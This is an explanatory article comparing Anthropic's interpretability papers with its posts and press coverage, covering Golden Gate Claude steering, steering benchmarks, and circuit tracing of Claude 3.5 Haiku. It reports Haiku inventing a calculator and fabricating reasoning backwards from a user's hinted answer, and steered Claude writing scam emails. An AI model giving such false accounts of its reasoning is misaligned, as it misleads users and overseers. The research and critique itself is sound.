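Anthropic's post described the steering as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. Taken literally, this is a fair description of the intervention, because the researchers changed one feature by a known amount, left the rest of the activation alone and could undo the change by switching the steering off.

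Readers are likely to think "surgical" describes the results too, and that the rest of the model's behaviour stayed intact. The pretzel recipe is a counterexample, and Anthropic had not yet measured how much damage steering does. The paper also confidently described steering as "remarkably effective at modifying model outputs in specific, interpretable ways". So "surgical" didn't add much to the paper's claim, but the post left out the paper's caveats.

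One of those caveats was that the researchers hadn't rigorously compared feature steering with other methods. They had tried a simpler method on seven concepts. To get a steering direction for each concept, they took the model's average activation on one or two examples with the concept and subtracted its average activation on examples without it. This worked about as well as the feature in two cases and failed in five. But they had picked cases in which feature steering was already known to work, which favoured features, and they said the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples.

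Even an exact change to one feature can have side effects, because features share the same numbers. In the toy example, setting the bridge feature to −30 changes the activation from (3, 1) to (−30, 1). The encoder's strength for the "code bug" feature, whose direction is (−0.6, −0.8), then rises from zero to 18 − 0.8 = 17.2. Any later layer that reads this direction will respond as if the text contained a serious bug, although the researcher changed only the bridge feature.

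The demo also did little to show that Anthropic understood the model. It showed that a feature pushes answers towards the bridge, but explaining how the model gets from "$10" to a toll would require tracing the steps in between.

Anthropic wrote in the post that the same techniques can change the strength of features related to deception or dangerous code, and that "with further research" the work could help make models safer. Templeton and colleagues wrote more bluntly that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety".

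In most of the examples in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, steering made the model behave worse. With a scam email feature at ten times its maximum, Claude wrote a fraudulent request for money it would normally have refused to write. With a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum, it alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. In a more encouraging example, Claude was asked to forget a word. It normally claimed that it had, which is impossible for this kind of model, but it answered accurately when a feature for openness and honesty was turned up. However, this was a single prompt, and a safety measure has to work across a very large number of them.

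### Anthropic's October 2024 test

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported the kind of measurements that the demo had lacked. Researchers steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, each at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with the standard tests MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and PubMedQA (questions on biomedical research). They measured bias with the BBQ benchmark, which covers nine kinds of social bias, and with questions about abortion and immigration.

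Steering between −5 and 5 did little harm to general ability for any of the 29 features, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The earlier paper measured steering in multiples of a feature's maximum. If this scale is the same, the bridge feature's setting of 10 was twice the upper limit, though the researchers did not test the bridge feature itself.

Within the usable range, many features had effects that matched their labels. Raising a "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. This appears to mean 50 percentage points, since the post also describes a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a decrease of 25%.

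The side effects were sometimes larger than the intended effects. The same anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Turning up a "gender bias awareness" feature made the model more biased, raising its gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%.

In the May 2024 paper, Templeton and colleagues listed as a possible problem that a feature's effects might differ from what the texts that activate it suggest, but wrote that they had seen no evidence of this. By October, Anthropic researchers had found some, and they concluded that steering "may not yet be a reliable way" to change a model's answers in one chosen respect.

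The researchers also found two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, that tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without reducing accuracy on the benchmark. But in a small side experiment on the political questions, prompting had effects about as strong and as well targeted as steering. The study covered 29 features out of millions, and its estimates are noisy because they rest on ten sampled answers per question.

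### AxBench compares steering with prompting

Researchers have good reason to want an alternative to prompting, since users can sometimes talk a model out of its instructions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering was good enough to replace prompting, using two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing SAE features. The paper illustrates the method with the Golden Gate Bridge.

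Each technique had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model then rated every answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether the concept was present ($c$), whether the answer followed the instruction ($i$) and whether it was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. If Willison's recipe got 2 for mentioning the bridge, 2 for fluency and 0 for how well it worked as a recipe, its overall score would be 0. If that last rating were 1, the overall score would be 1.5.

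| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Extra training of a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | A direction trained on labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | The direction of the feature with the matching label | 0.165 |

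Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE steering. Difference in means, the simple method that had mostly failed in Anthropic's seven cases, beat SAEs by a smaller margin. It won 59% of their head-to-head comparisons (counting ties as half a win), and it had labelled examples of each concept to work from. With every steering method, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions.

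The comparison put SAEs at a disadvantage because their feature labels came from an automated process that tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is at least partly why the scores were low. A feature with the wrong label will fail the steering test even if it steers well toward some other concept.

### How SAE researchers replied

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the problem was the choice of features. Some features mainly detect what is in the input, others mainly affect what the model writes next, and few do both well. A feature that detected the word "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strengths, and at a high strength it made the model repeat "school". A feature that promoted "hair" led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

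They filtered features with a quick test, turning each one up on a neutral opening ("In my experience,") and checking whether the words associated with it became more likely. On AxBench with the 9B model, the best scores with filtering were 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 reported by Wu and colleagues. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both.

Those figures overstate the filter's effect. Arad and colleagues already scored 0.293 and 0.387 without filtering, so a good part of the improvement came from other differences in their set-up. Filtering also removes the features that are hard to steer with, and probably their concepts too, whereas the score for prompting covers all 500 concepts. Still, Arad and colleagues showed that SAEs can do much better than AxBench had suggested. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that better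 selection brought a further improvement, averaging 52.5% over the strongest competing method on three models.

In a later reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenged the labels. They matched features to the tags that people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per site and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. SAE steering then came close to AxBench's LoRA score, though prompting still scored higher. They also found that the automated judge had given some answers a zero for a concept they clearly contained, so some of AxBench's low scores may be measurement errors.

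Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering for everyday products. They call it "*controlled* damage" to the model and consider it useful in research for confirming that a feature does what its label suggests. Confirming this was also the main purpose of Anthropic's original bridge experiment.

### Can anyone else reproduce it?

Louapre, who works at the AI company Hugging Face, wanted to know why the demo had worked so well when AxBench's results were so poor. He knew of no public reproduction, so he tried one on Llama 3.1 8B, using a middle-layer feature that responds to the Eiffel Tower. The feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77.

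The usable range was narrow and depended on the question. When Louapre asked the model who it was, adding the feature at a strength of 8 made it claim to be a large metal structure, and a strength of 11 produced gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 worked. Anything above 20, about four times the feature's maximum, almost always produced gibberish. Anthropic had used five to ten times the maximum on Claude, and Louapre couldn't explain the difference. Claude 3 Sonnet may work at higher strengths because it is larger, but outsiders can't test this without its weights.

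He did get better results by holding the feature at a fixed value, as Anthropic had, than by adding to it. Steering with several Eiffel Tower features at once helped only slightly. A plain instruction to mention the tower in every answer still beat everything else he tried.

### Steering in 2026

Researchers are still working on how to choose the right feature and limit side effects, the two problems these tests exposed. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual method, choosing the features that correlate most strongly with the desired behaviour, often misses the most effective ones.

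*Dr. No* (2026) deals with the side effects of steering in models that answer questions about images. The steering is meant to make a model decline questions it can't answer, but steering every input equally hard risks making it decline questions it could have answered correctly. The paper proposes multiplying the steering by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how active the features linked to declining already are. The gate stays near 0 when there is little sign that the question is unanswerable. Golden Gate Claude had no such gate, and its bridge feature stayed at the same high value whether the user asked about San Francisco or pretzels.

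## How did a map of features become news of a breakthrough in May 2024?

When Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on 21 May 2024, its post about the paper called the result "a significant advance". The New York Times and Time then reported that Anthropic had announced a breakthrough. The post had already made stronger claims than the paper, mainly about novelty and safety. Journalists strengthened some claims, toned down at least one, and kept many of the post's caveats. They almost never mentioned the caveats that appeared only in the paper.

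### What the paper found

Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer model had left it unclear whether SAEs would find understandable features in a large commercial model, but they did in Claude 3 Sonnet. In one test, Templeton and colleagues picked 100 features and 100 neurons at random. They had Claude 3 Opus describe each one and then use the description to predict where else it would be active. On average, the features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons. This is better evidence about features in general than the bridge example, because the researchers hadn't picked these features for being easy to interpret.

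Reports differed on the number of features. The largest SAE had room for 33,554,432, but about 65% were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 11.7 million, which the paper rounds to 12 million. Kevin Roose's story for the New York Times, which Deccan Herald reprinted, gave "roughly 10 million", a little below the paper's figure. AI News' *Anthropic's "LLM Genome Project"* (2024), an issue of a newsletter with machine-written summaries, put 34 million in its headline, almost three times the number of live features.

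The number of features depends on the size of the SAE, so even 12 million isn't a count of the concepts inside Claude. For the same model, the smallest SAE had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones.

The map also had large gaps. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. With 12 million live features, a concept had roughly an even chance of getting its own feature if it came up about once in every 12 million tokens of training data. A concept that came up once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features for the same chance, though the model can still represent such a concept by combining several features. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding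 every feature. The features they did find left up to 35% of the variance in that one layer's activations unexplained.

Some of the best evidence that Claude uses these features came from switching them off. The researchers gave it an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They set each active feature to zero, one at a time, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right answer, Sacramento, over Albany. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. When the sentence was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected. Templeton and colleagues called the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and with some other prompts the method revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

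The paper's most basic limitation appears under the heading "Inability to Evaluate". The researchers want features that correctly describe how the model works, but training an SAE doesn't measure whether they do, and there is no known correct set to compare them with. The researchers wrote that it was unclear whether their measurements were "really getting at the fundamental thing we care about".

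"Scaling Monosemanticity" argued that the mere existence of features for deception or bioweapons shouldn't change anyone's opinion of how dangerous models are, since badly trained or manipulated models were already known to misbehave in these ways. A feature for harmful AI might be active because the model is explaining that the model itself is harmless.

### What Anthropic's post added

In the post, Anthropic compared the increase in scale to going from a backyard bottle rocket to a Saturn V. It described the features as "a rough conceptual map" of the model's internal states halfway through its computation, which is fair. The title, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, doesn't indicate that the map is rough or that it covers only the states at that halfway point.

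The post also described the features as "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world and uses those representations. Its evidence was that turning features up had changed Claude's behaviour in matching ways. The paper similarly calls the steering results "compelling evidence" that the researchers' interpretations match how the model uses the features. The post's claim, qualified by "likely", wasn't much stronger.

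However, steering is weak evidence of what a feature does at its normal strength. The Kobe Bryant experiment is better evidence because it removed features that were active at that strength, but Anthropic left it out of the post. Anthropic also left out the researchers' admission that they had no good way to evaluate the features. A later version of the paper has an abstract, missing from the original web version, in which Templeton and colleagues write that they "lack rigorous methods" for checking whether features "faithfully capture model computations". Reporters in May 2024 may not have had that sentence, but they could have read the paper's section on evaluation.

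The clearest exaggeration in the post concerns safety. A test set is data that researchers keep out of training to check what a model has learned. The paper describes it as "one hope" that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", which would reveal whether a model that seems safe in training will stay safe afterwards. It adds that researchers would first need to know that their analysis still works in unfamiliar situations. The post says that the techniques "can provide" such a test set and omits this condition.

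Anthropic was more careful elsewhere in the post. It wrote that a feature for sycophantic praise meant only that Claude could be sycophantic, not that it would be. The post ended with a paragraph of caveats, including that Anthropic still needed to show that the safety-related features could improve safety.

### Was it the "first ever detailed look"?

Anthropic twice called the research "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model". The words "modern, production-grade" limit that claim. The AI newsletter Understanding AI noted that a lot of earlier interpretability work had used models like GPT-2, which are too small for real applications, whereas people were using Claude 3 Sonnet for real tasks. Templeton and colleagues presented their work as scaling up a known method and cited several other groups that had used it.

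Anthropic's claim, with its qualifiers, is probably true of published work, if examining one layer counts as a "detailed look". It's harder to know what other companies had done privately. OpenAI published a similar analysis of GPT-4 16 days later, so that project must have been well advanced when Anthropic announced its own.

Some writers dropped the qualifiers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* opened with the claim that researchers had glimpsed the workings of "the AI mind" for the first time. That can't be right, and the same story later mentions Anthropic's earlier work on a small model. VentureBeat also quoted the "first ever" sentence from the company's announcement as if it came from the paper, which made it look like a scientific finding.

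Roose, by contrast, wrote that other researchers had seen similar things in small and medium-sized models, and that Anthropic was "among the first" to apply the techniques to a full-size one. His claim was weaker than the company's, so newspapers don't always make research claims more exaggerated.

### Where did "breakthrough" come from?

Roose wrote that the researchers had announced "what they called a major breakthrough". Time reported that Anthropic had "announced it had made a breakthrough" towards solving the black box problem, the difficulty of knowing why an AI system gives a particular answer. It also reported that Chris Olah, who led the research, saw the work as a breakthrough. Neither Roose nor Time directly quoted anyone using the word.

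Anthropic's public documents offer no obvious source for the word "breakthrough". The post contains the phrases "significant advance", "discovery" and "important milestone". Two days later, Anthropic launched the bridge demo with a post about "a major new research paper" in which it "began to map out" the model. The AI News summary of Anthropic's posts on X contains "first detailed look" but not "breakthrough", though a machine-written summary is weak evidence of the original wording. Anthropic's brochure for business customers doesn't use the word either, and it came out too late to have influenced the first stories, because it describes the bridge demo as already over.

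The company post also links to a policy memo. Gizmodo quoted a memo in which the researchers say they can "begin to understand model behavior" by seeing which features respond to an input. Time quoted a summary from Anthropic that may be the same memo, since Time's quotations aren't in the post. One of those quotations describes a single neuron that might respond to semicolons, burritos and the Golden Gate Bridge. Neither outlet quotes a passage that contains the word "breakthrough".

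That leaves the interviews as a likely source. Both Roose and Time's reporter, Billy Perrigo, spoke to Olah, who may well have used the word. If he did, they were right to attribute it to Anthropic, but otherwise they made their own summary look like the company's claim. They could easily have reached that summary themselves. On the day of the announcement, *Anthropic Unveils New Interpretability Research*, from Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools to AI developers, called the work a "breakthrough in interpretability" without attributing the word to anyone. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* was more sceptical, writing that the researchers "claim they've had a breakthrough".

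Whether "breakthrough" is a fair word depends on what it refers to. Templeton and colleagues wrote that there had been major concern that the method wouldn't work on large models, and they showed that it did. This was a big step for specialists. It was much less of a breakthrough in understanding why Claude gives a particular answer, and the researchers called their work "very preliminary".

### Comparing the claims

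The headline over Roose's story was more modest than the story itself. The Star reprinted it as *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (2024), with a photo caption saying that the researchers "claim to have found clues". Another reprint, Roose's *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (2024) in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, has a similar line under the headline. Time's headline, as quoted on the blog page *Can Anthropic Break Into the AI Black Box?* (2024), said only that a new discovery "Could Change" the fact that no one truly knows how AI systems work. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), however, had a bolder headline than its story.

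| Comparison | Paper | Company post | Story | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One layer of one model, with most features probably still missing | "A rough conceptual map" of the middle layer | Axios: researchers mapped "portions of the 'mind'" | Axios: scientists "map a language model's brain" |
| Mental states | The model "starts to self-identify" as the bridge | Claude became "effectively obsessed" with the bridge | VentureBeat: "a little like AI mind control" | VentureBeat: Anthropic "tricked Claude into thinking" it was the bridge |
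| Safety benefit | "One hope" is a test set for safety | The techniques "can provide" one | Time: suppressing a feature makes Claude write harmless code | No safety claim in the Times, Time, Axios or VentureBeat headlines |
| Novelty | A known method, applied to a much larger model | "First ever detailed look" inside a production-grade model | Times: "a major breakthrough", but "among the first" | Times: "a little less mysterious" |

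The largest gap between a story and its headline was in how much of the model had been mapped. People who saw only the Axios headline would have thought the map was complete, but Axios wrote "portions" in its first sentence and explained later that the features found were a fraction of the total. It also warned that researchers might have to catalogue each model's features separately, a useful caution that isn't in Anthropic's post.

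The mental terms used for the model came partly from the researchers. When they turned on a feature for addition in code that didn't add anything, they wrote that the model was "'tricked' into believing" it had been asked to add. VentureBeat's headline used almost the same phrase about the bridge, so any objection to the headline's wording also applies to the paper.

The stories in The Times, Time, Axios and VentureBeat also left out some much more sensational results, as did Anthropic's post. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude questions such as how it felt and what was going on in its head. The most active features included one for ghosts and souls and another for an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The researchers warned that this didn't mean Claude was conscious or had malicious goals, and suggested that its picture of itself drew on common stories about AI.

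Time went beyond the paper's experiment when it reported that researchers could make Claude write a security flaw by stimulating an "unsafe code" feature, and harmless code by suppressing it. In the paper's example, ordinary Claude already wrote the program safely, and the researchers introduced the flaw by setting the feature to five times its maximum. The closest they came to a repair was with a different feature, for errors in code. When they set it to a large negative value, the model once rewrote a faulty program without the bug, but the effect was sensitive to the exact prompt. Perrigo may have relied on Anthropic's summary or on what he heard in an interview, so the error may not be his. But his readers would have thought Anthropic had shown it could make Claude's code safer by turning a feature down.

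Wired's story, headlined "AI Is a Black Box. Anthropic Figured Out a Way to Look Inside", overstated the result more subtly. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, Steven Levy described the features as "a sort of Rosetta Stone" for Claude's neural network. The Rosetta Stone helped scholars read hieroglyphs because it had the same text in Greek, which they already knew. The researchers had nothing like the Greek text, which was the problem they described under "Inability to Evaluate".

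### Which caveats survived?

The table shows which of seven caveats from the paper appeared in the post and in four news stories.

| Caveat in the paper | Company post | New York Times | Time | Axios | VentureBeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The features come from one layer | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| They are only a small part of the total | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding the rest would be extremely expensive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
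| Finding features doesn't explain how the model uses them | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The work hasn't shown that any feature is useful for safety | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| The SAE leaves up to 35% of the variance unexplained | No | No | No | No | No |
| The researchers have no reliable way to evaluate the features | No | No | No | In part | No |

All four stories kept at least two of the five caveats in Anthropic's post. Two other caveats, which the post left out, were almost entirely missing from the news as well. The exception was Axios, which quoted a remark from deep in the paper's list of limitations. The researchers wrote that they didn't know how many features there were or how they would know they had found them all, "if that's even the right frame!" This isn't quite an admission that the features might be wrong, but none of the other three stories came as close.

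This resembles health news, where stories were more likely to include a caveat when the press release did, but four stories are far too few to establish the pattern here. Length and audience also matter, since few editors would use space in a story for general readers to discuss unexplained variance.

Specialist writers tended to go into more detail. The Decoder, a site that covers AI, repeated the paper's warning that a bioweapons or deception feature doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, pointed out that 65% of the features were dead.

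Few of the stories included much outside scrutiny. Time quoted only Olah and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Roose found an independent expert, Jacob Andreas of MIT, who called the work a hopeful sign that interpretability might be possible on a large scale. But Andreas had reviewed a summary of the research, so his comment didn't verify the details. Gizmodo noted that Anthropic could have business reasons for presenting its research as it did, and told readers to read the public paper and decide for themselves. That was sensible advice, although readers could check only the paper's argument and couldn't check its experiments.

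### From an MRI scan to an AI audit

Amodei told Time that the ability to change features suggested that Anthropic was "starting to make progress" on something like an X-ray or MRI of an AI model. He said the aim was to look inside a model directly, "like scanning the brain instead of interviewing someone".

The comparison works well for the difference between examining a model and asking it questions. A model's answer about itself may be wrong or deceptive, and its activations are a separate source of evidence. The comparison works less well for reliability, because doctors can check a scan against surgery, tissue samples and the later course of a disease, while the researchers had no equivalent way to confirm the features that an SAE found. Amodei's phrase "starting to make progress" was cautious, but Time was less careful in its own description, writing that the researchers had developed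 a technique for "essentially scanning the 'brain'" of a model.

A version of the comparison soon appeared in legal commentary. *Researchers Announce Breakthrough in AI Audit Capabilities* (2024), a note on the US law firm Robinson+Cole's blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, described the process as "somewhat akin to a CAT scan" and linked to Anthropic's post for details. The note called the work a promising step for AI auditing, and suggested that it might lead to regulation of individual features and give people suing AI developers new arguments.

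Neither the paper nor the post had announced an audit capability. To clear a model of deception, an auditor would need to know that a deception feature turns on reliably whenever the model deceives someone. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had difficulty measuring this reliability even for simple features. The auditor would also need to know that no important feature was missing, and the researchers were sure that most were missing. The predictions about regulation and lawsuits were hedged with "may", but the title presented the capability as one that researchers had already announced.

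The law firm also wrote that features for harmful topics normally activate when a user asks Claude to think about those topics, and that Claude's "ethical guardrails" then keep it from drawing on those features. This explanation isn't in Anthropic's post. It is a plausible account of how safety training might work, but the experiments didn't test it. A lawyer who relied on the note could mistake the explanation for a finding.

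Anthropic later encouraged a similar idea in its business brochure, which offered companies in regulated industries the prospect of an "audit trail" for explaining a model's answers. The brochure describes the research as early-stage. An audit trail would require explaining how a model uses its features, and the May 2024 post had been clear that finding features doesn't explain this. Within the team, Olah was still thinking about the obstacles, and in July 2024 he contributed a note called "The Next Five Hurdles" to the team's *Circuits Updates*.

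### Similar results from OpenAI and Google

Two rival laboratories announced work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that summer. On 6 June 2024, OpenAI published *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, which described an SAE with 16 million features. About 7% of them were dead, leaving roughly 15 million, more than Anthropic had found in its largest run. On 31 July, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Anyone could download them and test the features, which was impossible with Claude.

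OpenAI included one of its most damaging caveats in its own post. When it replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. This comparison shows what an SAE misses more clearly than the percentage of variance explained, because it measures the effect on performance. Anthropic's post had no comparable figure.

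Wired covered the OpenAI result under the headline "OpenAI Offers a Peek Inside the Guts of ChatGPT". This was more modest than its headline about Anthropic two weeks earlier, though the method was the same and the model was probably larger. Unlike the Anthropic story, this one presented the research against the background of former employees' accusations, made only days before, that OpenAI was reckless. Gemma Scope was mainly a set of tools for other researchers, and MIT Technology Review's story about it came out in November, more than three months after the release. The headline was "Google DeepMind has a new way to look inside an AI's 'mind'", although OpenAI and Anthropic had already published results from the same kind of method.

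## How did circuit tracing become the story that AI plans ahead and sometimes lies?

The story that AI plans ahead came mainly from one rhyming couplet, and the story that it sometimes lies came from a trigonometry problem in which the user suggested an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported both in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* as case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They had good evidence that the model picked candidate rhymes before it wrote the line. They also showed that it worked backwards from the user's answer while appearing to calculate, which is misleading but not clearly a lie.

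### How researchers build the graph

To build the replacement model for circuit tracing, Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder, which predicts a component's output from its input. An SAE instead rebuilds the activation it receives. Each feature in their transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder they trained for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

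In the graph for a prompt, the input to a feature $t$ is the sum of the arrows that lead into it:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection from $s$ to $t$. Each product is the value of one arrow in the graph. In a made-up example, a "rhymes with -it" feature has strength 2 and a "carrot" feature has strength 1. If their weights into a "rabbit" feature are 1.5 and 0.8, the arrows are 3 and 0.8, and the total for "rabbit" is 3.8. If "habit" gets the same rhyme arrow and nothing from "carrot", its total is 3. The graph would then show that both words fit the rhyme and that the "carrot" feature gives "rabbit" the higher total.

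The graph also contains error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They feed into other nodes, but nobody can interpret them or trace them back. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware written in jumbled letters, almost all the nodes on the jumbled text were error nodes, so they couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal.

A program then prunes the graph by removing the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output. It scales the arrows into each node so that their sizes add up to 1. To find a node's influence, it multiplies the arrows along each path from that node to the output and adds up the results. If a planning feature supplies 50% of the input to "say rabbit", and "say rabbit" supplies 60% of the input to the output, that path contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A direct arrow of 0.1 from the planning feature to the output would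 bring the feature's influence to 0.4.

Researchers then label the surviving features and group those with similar roles by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. A box marked "rabbit" in a published diagram is therefore a researcher's summary of several features.

The graph is a hypothesis until researchers test it by altering features in Claude itself. Lindsey and colleagues decided how to label and group the features before measuring the effects, which made it harder to fit their explanation to the results. But they usually tried a change at several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

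### How much does the method capture?

Without corrections for a particular prompt, the best replacement model for a small, 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test was fairly hard because the researchers left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. The 50% figure is not for Haiku, whose transcoder did worse than the small model's on a different measure, the error in reproducing the model's internal outputs (21.7% against 11.5%).

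Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published case studies all come from that quarter, and even they capture only a small part of what the model does.

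Freezing attention is one reason for the failures. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when asked which year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this choice to a feature that marks the correct answer, but didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

### The carrot and the rabbit

The researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing word by word, with features for the rhyme and the meaning combining to favour "rabbit" only at the end.

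The graph led back to the line break, before the second line began. Features on the last word of "grab it" activated features for the rhyme sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then influenced the last word of the second line. They also influenced the word "like", through features that prepare for a comparison, so the model seemed to be building the line towards its rhyme.

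The interventions support this account:

| Change at the line break | How the second line ended |
|---|---|
| None | "rabbit" |
| Suppress "rabbit" | "habit" |
| Suppress the rhyme sound | "jaguar" |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit", insert "green" | "green" |

Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the earlier words of the line, which became "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison. When the researchers made the "green" change at tokens other than the line break, the ending stayed the same. This is good evidence that the line break mattered, and it would be hard to explain if the model chose its rhyme only at the last moment.

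They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. Two words and 25 poems make 50 attempts, so this probably means 35 successes, with a sampling error of about 13 percentage points either way. Some results were odd, such as the line "Who loved to chat like a rabbit" in a poem about "a bot named Claude".

The 70% measures how often an artificial plan controls the ending, not how often Haiku makes a plan itself. For the latter, Lindsey and colleagues report only that they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed the plans in the other half, or there may have been none.

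### The maths problem with a hint

The other case study is about chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The researchers compared three prompts. For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku using the square root of 64, as it claimed. For the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily calculate, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. The graph showed no calculation, although the researchers couldn't rule out that their method had missed one.

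In the third prompt, Haiku again had to find the cosine of 23,423, and then multiply it by 5. This time the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed the model dividing the user's 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The true value is about 0.755 (in radians), close enough that a reader might not have suspected the figure was invented.

When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, its reasoning consistently ended at the new answer. But in the square-root problem, it kept getting the right answer whatever the user suggested.

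This is convincing evidence about that prompt, but Lindsey and colleagues call the example "somewhat artificial", and they already had a clear guess about what they would find. An auditor who doesn't know which answer is suspect would have a much harder job.

### From the post to the headlines

Anthropic's post made a slightly stronger claim about planning than the paper did. The researchers wrote that Haiku "often" activates features for possible rhymes before writing a line. Anthropic wrote that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead", which sounds as if it always does. In the carrot couplet, the planned word is seven words away. The post cited poetry as the evidence but omitted that the researchers had found planned words in only half of the poems.

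Fortune's coverage of this point was more careful than the company's. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, wrote that Claude learns "some longer-range planning", at least for some tasks. Joshua Batson, one of the researchers, went further, telling VentureBeat that this kind of planning is "probably happening all over the place". In the paper, the team had said only that it suspected similar mechanisms elsewhere but couldn't guarantee it.

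VentureBeat's headline said that AI "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies". The article describes reasoning that doesn't match the model's internal activity and quotes the researchers' terms, "bullshitting" and "motivated reasoning", but never uses the word "lies". The headline also omits that the evidence of planning came from poems and that the "lies" involved calculating cosines.

In its post, Anthropic doesn't use the word "lie" either, but it suggests a motive. It describes the model's argument as "designed to agree with the user" and offers to "catch it in the act" of making up "fake reasoning". The researchers had not found out why the model used the hint. In the paper, they conjectured that features for sycophancy might be involved, but their graphs didn't show it. Kahn then wrote in Fortune that Claude is "capable of lying" about its reasoning to please a user, presenting the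 conjectured motive as part of the discovery.

Kahn also misreported another prompt. He wrote that the model makes up a reasoning process when asked "an easier question" that it can answer almost instantly, and quoted Batson saying there was no sign of the calculation. In Anthropic's post, almost the same sentence as Batson's refers to the cosine of a large number, which was too hard for the model.

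Time left out the maths problem and mentioned lying only as something that future research might detect, but it overstated what the method could show. In *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, Perrigo wrote that researchers could see "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits were active at any step. Researchers can record every number in the model, but the features and circuits are a partial reconstruction. The story later quotes Anthropic's caveat that the method "only captures a fraction of the total computation", even on short prompts.

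MIT Technology Review's headline had a similar problem. As tomatoguy reproduced it on the discussion site Slashdot, it read *Anthropic can now track the bizarre inner workings* "of a large language model", and it did not mention that the tracking often fails. TechSpot more accurately wrote that Anthropic had mapped "some of the inner workings" of Haiku. In the trade press, Waters (2025), in *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought*, was also more modest than his headline and described "a step toward" understanding these models.

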